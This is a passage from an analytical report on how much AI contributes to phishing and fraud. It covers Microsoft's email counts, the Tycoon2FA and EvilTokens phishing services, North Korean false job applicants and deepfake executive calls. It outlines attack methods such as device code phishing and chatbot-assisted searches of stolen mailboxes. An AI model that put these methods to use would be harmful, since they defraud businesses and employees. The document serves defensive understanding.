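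Other counts disagree even about the direction of the trend. APWG's *Trends Report Q2 2026* (2026) found that phishing attacks rose 10.1% in the second quarter, and that June's total of 425,808 was the highest for any month since April 2023. Microsoft's count for June was more than 5,000 times as large, so the two clearly measure different things. APWG also depends on reports, which mail filters can stop from reaching it.

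None of this contradicts DeGrippo's view that AI's advantage comes from better targeting, not more emails. An attacker who gets more clicks per email might even send fewer. But the email totals don't support that view either, since they could look much the same if attackers had never used AI.

### What the emails contained

The reports' descriptions of the messages themselves are more informative about AI. In the second quarter, between 87% and 92% of the first emails in business email compromise attacks were generic, along the lines of "Are you at your desk?", up from 82% to 84% in the first quarter. Attackers don't need a language model to write such emails, although business email compromise had seemed a natural place for AI to help. AI could be much more useful once the victim replies and the attacker has to keep up a believable conversation, but Microsoft's breakdown covers only the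 opening message.

Several of the largest campaigns also used very little writing. On March 17, attackers sent more than 1.5 million messages to over 179,000 organizations, and according to Microsoft the emails had almost no text in the body. To persuade recipients, the attackers relied on a subject line about a payment or document and an attached file. The login pages ran on several rented services, including Tycoon2FA and EvilTokens.

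Personalization at scale is not by itself a sign of AI. On June 1, someone reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organizations in under three hours, posing first as sales executives who wanted customer payment records and then as bosses who wanted their salary paid into a new account. Microsoft said personalizing emails on this scale would not be practical by hand. It traced the work to an ordinary script that filled in names and addresses, much like a mail merge, and didn't mention AI. Two weeks later, another campaign reached over 107,000 people with an attachment whose filename still contained an unfilled placeholder for the date.

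These examples are biased toward campaigns that are easy to spot. Microsoft chose notable ones, several of them very large, and a large campaign stands out because its messages have so much in common. An attacker who used AI to write 5,000 unrelated emails would leave a much less obvious pattern.

### Tycoon2FA

After the click rates, DeGrippo's April post discusses at length Tycoon2FA, the rented MFA-bypass service. Microsoft linked it to nearly 100,000 compromised organizations since 2023 and to tens of millions of phishing emails a month. DeGrippo writes that at its peak it accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked each month. That figure must refer to a narrower category than the billions of emails in the quarterly reports, since tens of millions would be only a percent or so of those.

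DeGrippo uses Tycoon2FA as a parallel to AI, not as a case of AI-powered phishing. The service gave ordinary criminals a way around MFA that they couldn't have built themselves, and DeGrippo says that this is "exactly what AI is doing" with other skills. The post contains no claim that AI wrote the lures or ran the service. The analogy is good because in both cases attackers can easily get a difficult skill, but it provides no evidence about how often they use AI.

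In early March 2026, Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, working with Europol and other companies, seized 330 of Tycoon2FA's domains. Phishing linked to the service fell by 15% that month, 22% in April and 74% in May. By June it was down to 1.2 million messages, which Microsoft describes as a 92% decline from the monthly average of 15.1 million in the second half of 2025. Microsoft also says no other service had taken over at a similar scale. The seizure probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because volume had already more than halved in January. Microsoft suggested that the holidays and its action against RedVDS, a service many Tycoon2FA customers used to send email, may have contributed to that earlier drop.

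Tycoon2FA phishing fell between February and June, even though attackers could get AI-written text just as easily at the end of that period as at the start. This supports Proofpoint's old argument that a phishing operation needs infrastructure as well as words. Email phishing as a whole fell much less over the same months, however, so most attackers evidently had other ways to reach people.

### Why the counts can't identify the writer

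Microsoft's totals also include only what its systems detected. If AI helped more messages get past the filters, the count could go down while the threat went up. And the totals count a crude email sent to a million people as a million attacks, but a carefully researched email to one finance director as one.

To check the 54% against real attacks, Microsoft would need to identify which delivered emails AI had written, measure how often people clicked on them, and compare that rate with the rate for human-written emails sent to similar targets. Identifying the AI-written emails is the hardest step, as Hassold pointed out. *SoK* cites an industry report that found signs of AI use in 82.6% of the phishing emails it analyzed, but the accuracy of that figure depends on the method used to recognize AI text.

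Email counts also miss attackers who have moved elsewhere. By the end of June, Microsoft was detecting nearly ten times as many malicious calls per week on Teams, its workplace chat and calling service, as in mid-2025. Many of the callers posed as the IT help desk. The number of calls doesn't show how many callers used synthetic voices.

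## Impersonation, false identities and deepfakes in reported cases

Email counts don't measure what happens after a victim replies, joins a video call or hires the attacker. In DeGrippo's six-stage account of AI use, attackers at this stage refine altered voices, deepfakes and tailored messages until people struggle to tell them from genuine ones. Investigators have described several such attacks in enough detail to distinguish AI's part from the work people still had to do.

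Cases like these show what attackers can do, but not how often they do it. Security companies mostly write about attacks that are new, large or recently stopped, and the use of AI makes a case more newsworthy. Many victims never report the fraud. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million business email compromise attacks in the first quarter of 2026, and a few well-documented cases could be typical of those attacks or very unusual.

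### Jasper Sleet's false job applicants

Jasper Sleet is Microsoft's name for a scheme in which North Korean IT workers use false identities and lie about where they are to get remote jobs at foreign companies. Gerut (2025), in *Microsoft suspends 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts*, cites UN estimates that the scheme earns up to $600 million a year, which helps pay for the country's nuclear weapons. The workers do the jobs they are hired for, and some employers told Microsoft that the workers had been among their most talented staff.

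In a March 2026 report, Microsoft described how the workers use AI from the application onward. They ask chatbots for names that suit a particular nationality and for matching email addresses. They have chatbots pull the required skills out of job postings, then fit a false identity to each job. They use an app called Faceswap to put their own faces on stolen identity documents and to make polished headshots for résumés. In interviews, they use voice-changing software to hide their accents. Once hired, they use AI to write to colleagues in fluent English and keep up with the work.

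Genuine applicants use chatbots for cover letters too, so an AI company can't easily tell which requests are fraudulent. Greg Schlomer, the Microsoft analyst, made this point to DeGrippo on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast in March. Schlomer said that making believable personas used to limit the scheme, and that with AI the main limit is how many hours a day someone can spend applying. (The transcript runs this answer into DeGrippo's question, so it appears under DeGrippo's name.)

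The scheme also needs accomplices in the employers' countries, and AI doesn't supply those. Some Americans rent out their identities. Others keep the laptops that employers send out, and install software on them so that the workers can log in from abroad. One nail salon employee in Maryland held 13 remote jobs, which paid nearly $1 million, while North Koreans in China did the work. Accomplices have also stood in for workers at job interviews.

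In July 2025 Microsoft said it had not yet seen these workers combine altered voice with altered video, but warned that doing so might let them handle interviews themselves, without stand-ins. By March 2026 it was listing live voice changing and deepfake video overlays among the methods it had seen attackers use to hide their accent, gender or nationality. That list covers threat actors in general. Microsoft names Jasper Sleet as using altered voices and swapped faces in still pictures, so the report doesn't establish that the group now uses both altered voice and altered video in the same interview.

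The evidence that these identities are false is strong. The workers reuse names and email addresses, and their accounts sometimes log in from a Western country and from China or Russia too close together for anyone to have traveled between them. Microsoft also published two résumés for supposedly different people with versions of the same photo. Of these clues, only the photos involve AI. Microsoft doesn't explain how it learned what the workers typed into chatbots. The information may have come from an AI company, since these companies can often see what users type and Microsoft has worked with OpenAI to track another North Korean group.

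CyberScoop's *Microsoft warns North Korean threat groups are scaling up fake worker schemes* quotes Microsoft's finding that attackers were not yet using AI agents on a large scale, largely because the agents were unreliable. A human worker still had to choose the jobs, get through the interviews and satisfy a manager for months.

### Language errors and the August 2026 invoice fraud

Schlomer thought AI had also removed the best-known warning sign of phishing. The example was Emerald Sleet, a North Korean espionage group that has approached officials and policy experts in much the same way for nearly a decade. It sends them malware or, more recently, draws information out of them in ordinary conversation. Awareness training has long taught people to look for misspellings and odd punctuation. Schlomer asked, "That's all gone, so what do you tell people to look for?" DeGrippo replied that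 an attacker could ask the AI for a few natural-looking mistakes. That makes the problem worse, because the quality of the writing then reveals little about the sender.

This is right about what attackers could do, but in practice they are still careless. Microsoft (2026) described an example on September 10, a large fraud in which someone sent more than a million emails between August 3 and 5, nearly 88% of them to people in the United States. The sender posed as the chief executive or another senior executive of the recipient's own company and told accounts payable to send almost $50,000 to the software company ServiceNow. A detailed fake invoice followed the executive's signature. Below it were two supposedly forwarded emails in which the executive and ServiceNow's president discussed the purchase, which would explain the bill to a reader who wondered what it was for.

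Microsoft's examples of the subject lines include "ACH Parment", a misspelled reference to the US bank transfer system. The story also contradicted itself. In the forwarded emails, the executive asked ServiceNow to send the invoice straight to the recipient, with "no need to copy me", yet the invoice arrived from the executive. The forwarded emails also lacked the usual headers. A chatbot can easily fix spelling, but an attacker still has to notice the contradiction, and an accounts clerk who reads the whole thread might notice it first.

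The evidence that AI was involved is much weaker here than for Jasper Sleet. Microsoft points to the code behind the email template, which had long explanatory comments, neatly labeled sections and a very uniform structure. It also mentions em dashes and banners made of equals signs. But programmers wrote heavily commented templates long before chatbots existed, and em dashes are ordinary punctuation. Together these signs make AI use plausible, but Microsoft cautions that they don't establish how much of the campaign AI produced.

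AI may have written the template only once, if at all. The invoice numbers and the story stayed largely the same across the emails, while the names and company details changed. That looks like the mail merge Microsoft found behind the payroll and customer-records fraud in June. The attackers also had to register lookalike web addresses, get accounts with several email services, and arrange bank accounts to receive the money. Microsoft doesn't report that anyone paid, but a single payment would bring in almost five cents for every email sent, which probably explains why the attackers could tolerate the mistakes.

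### EvilTokens

The invoice fraudsters had to guess that a company might owe money to ServiceNow. With EvilTokens, an attacker could read a stolen mailbox and find out whom the company paid.

EvilTokens was a phishing service that criminals rented through Telegram for $1,500 up front and $500 a month. It launched in February 2026, and Microsoft and its partners took it offline in September under a US court order. Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud* that about 1,000 criminals had used it and that investigators linked it to more than 12,000 compromised mailboxes at over 10,000 organizations. The businesses defrauded included real estate firms, banks and healthcare providers, according to *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'* (Roberts, 2026).

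One of its most popular features was device code phishing. Typing a password on a television or printer is awkward, so some services display a short code that the user enters on a phone or computer instead. The criminal starts such a login and sends the code to the victim, who lets the criminal in by entering it on the real login page. DeGrippo discussed the service in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Eviltokens* (2026), a May episode recorded with the security company Huntress. The speakers pointed out that victims complete MFA just as their employers trained them to, but "they're doing it for the wrong session". A security key that checks the web address doesn't prevent this, because the address is genuine. DeGrippo suggested allowing device-code logins only in the situations where a company needs them.

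This trick works without AI, and EvilTokens used AI mainly to prepare the lure and to exploit the mailbox afterward. Microsoft described lures fitted to the victim's job, such as an invoice, a request for proposals or a manufacturing document. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, reported that once the criminal was in the mailbox, a chatbot could summarize and translate emails, find discussions of wire transfers, and identify which employees moved the money. It could then recommend whom to impersonate and draft the message. Microsoft said that this work used to take criminals days or weeks, and that EvilTokens largely automated it within minutes.

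Steven Masada, the lawyer who runs Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, said AI "helped them decide who to target, who to impersonate". That goes further than Microsoft's March report, which said that human operators kept control of targeting. DeGrippo and Hassold had expected something similar when they talked about searching stolen data and researching targets. DeGrippo's comparison of AI to a better spell check fits EvilTokens badly, because the chatbot was most useful before anyone wrote to the final victim.

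The evidence for the use of AI is unusually good because the AI was a feature of a product. The sellers advertised it on Telegram, and Microsoft examined the service itself, including preset prompts for finding invoices and the people who handled payments. Before the takedown, analysts were more cautious. In May DeGrippo said the lures were AI-generated "from what we can tell". Jamie Levy, who leads Huntress's work on attackers' tactics, said criminals had "most likely" used AI to automate the mailbox search. Huntress discovered the campaign by noticing logins from the same cloud provider at one customer after another, not from the wording of the lures, which were all different. Within 16 days it had found 344 affected organizations.

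It's less clear how much of the fraud depended on the chatbot. The 12,000 mailboxes include any that criminals broke into and then read by hand or ignored. Microsoft said it couldn't estimate total losses, but it matched EvilTokens activity to 13 FBI complaints with losses of about $1.7 million, averaging roughly $130,000 each. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase traced about $1.1 million in payments to the service from its customers. The documented losses are only about one and a half times those payments. Microsoft thinks many victims didn't report the fraud, which is very likely, but some customers may also have made little money.

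DeGrippo admired the tool's workmanship, saying its makers had set out to build the "super car" of phishing tools and seemed to want to be the best. In January, DeGrippo had described attackers who stop at good enough. The two descriptions fit different people. Sellers compete for subscribers, so they have a reason to keep improving the product, while subscribers can be as lazy as before and still use a very good tool. This makes the argument from attackers' laziness less reassuring, because even unambitious criminals can rent tools that ambitious developers build.

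People still did much of the work. Someone answered customers' support questions, subscribers chose which frauds to attempt, and an employee at the victim's company had to approve the payment. Even so, DeGrippo said that treating EvilTokens as "just phishing" underestimated it, acknowledging that the individual techniques weren't new but calling their combination an evolutionary step. London police arrested two men in September on suspicion of fraud-related and money-laundering offenses, then released them on bail while the investigation continued.

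### Deepfake calls that ask for money

Masada's account concerns written impersonation. The best description from inside Microsoft of a fake executive on a video call came in February 2025, when DeGrippo interviewed Kelly Bissell, the company's corporate vice president of fraud, on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast episode *Microsoft’s CVP of Fraud on Combating Ecosystem Abuse*. Bissell described a call on a platform other than Teams, in which a company's finance team saw what appeared to be its chief executive, with the right clothes and the right office behind her. The fake executive asked them to wire money for an acquisition, but the team stopped the fraud by checking back before paying.

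Bissell didn't name the company or explain how anyone established that the video was a deepfake, so the story is a useful illustration but weak evidence. Bissell said two minutes of footage is enough to imitate someone. DeGrippo agreed and said they had seen similar cases, but also called AI "just a new toolset" for attackers.

In 2024 the engineering company Arup confirmed that fraudsters had used a video call with deepfaked colleagues to get an employee in Hong Kong to pay out about $25 million. In its March report, Microsoft also says it has observed cloned voices of executives in phone scams and business email compromise, but it cites no particular case. DeGrippo's claim about deepfakes is therefore believable, though Microsoft has described the altered voices in Jasper Sleet's interviews and the tailored messages from EvilTokens in much more detail.

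Bissell's finance team did roughly what DeGrippo had advised newspaper readers to do in 2020. The check has to go through a phone number or account the company already knows, because even a fraudster who can imitate an executive's face perfectly won't receive a call to the real executive's phone.

### Storm-1811, an impersonation without observed AI

In mid-April 2024, Microsoft saw a ransomware group it calls Storm-1811 phoning people and posing as IT support. The callers persuaded victims to grant them access through Quick Assist, a Windows program that lets a helper connect to someone else's computer. Microsoft said in its April 2025 report, *AI-powered deception*, that it had not observed any use of AI in these attacks.

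A phone call leaves little to examine, so the callers may have used AI without anyone finding out. But they wouldn't need it. The help desk at a large company may never have spoken to the employee being impersonated, so any confident stranger can sound like the right person. The fake chief executive on Bissell's video call had to look like a particular woman whom the finance team knew. Deepfakes are most useful to attackers who have to impersonate someone the victim knows, and many frauds don't require that.

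The Storm-1811 case also makes it harder to credit AI with the success of other attacks. The group got into computers by phone without any AI that Microsoft could see, and business email compromise was profitable long before chatbots. When criminals use AI in a successful fraud, the fraud might well have succeeded without it, perhaps more slowly or against fewer people. A case report can't show whether it would have, because there is no matching attack without AI to compare it with.

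DeGrippo's levers of urgency, habit and emotion work without AI. They come up again in Microsoft's *Urgency, emotion, habit*, an interview about how a sophisticated scam unfolds. DeGrippo and Amy Hart treat scams as organized crime instead of the work of lone swindlers, and they discuss why anyone can be a target and why victims shouldn't feel ashamed. A call from fake IT support uses both urgency and habit, because the caller describes a problem that needs fixing now and the employee is used to doing what IT asks.

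Some criminals now use AI's popularity as bait, sending messages about a new model or a policy update from a familiar assistant. Microsoft (2026) compared these to the fake invoices and shipping notices of earlier years and concluded, "What has changed is the wrapper." That describes those lures fairly, but it would understate what changed with EvilTokens, whose chatbot did work that had previously taken a person days.

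Microsoft recommended countering calls like Storm-1811's by teaching employees how their real help desk contacts them and by limiting what each account can access, so that one deceived person can't expose the whole company. Each measure works as well against a synthetic voice as against a human caller.
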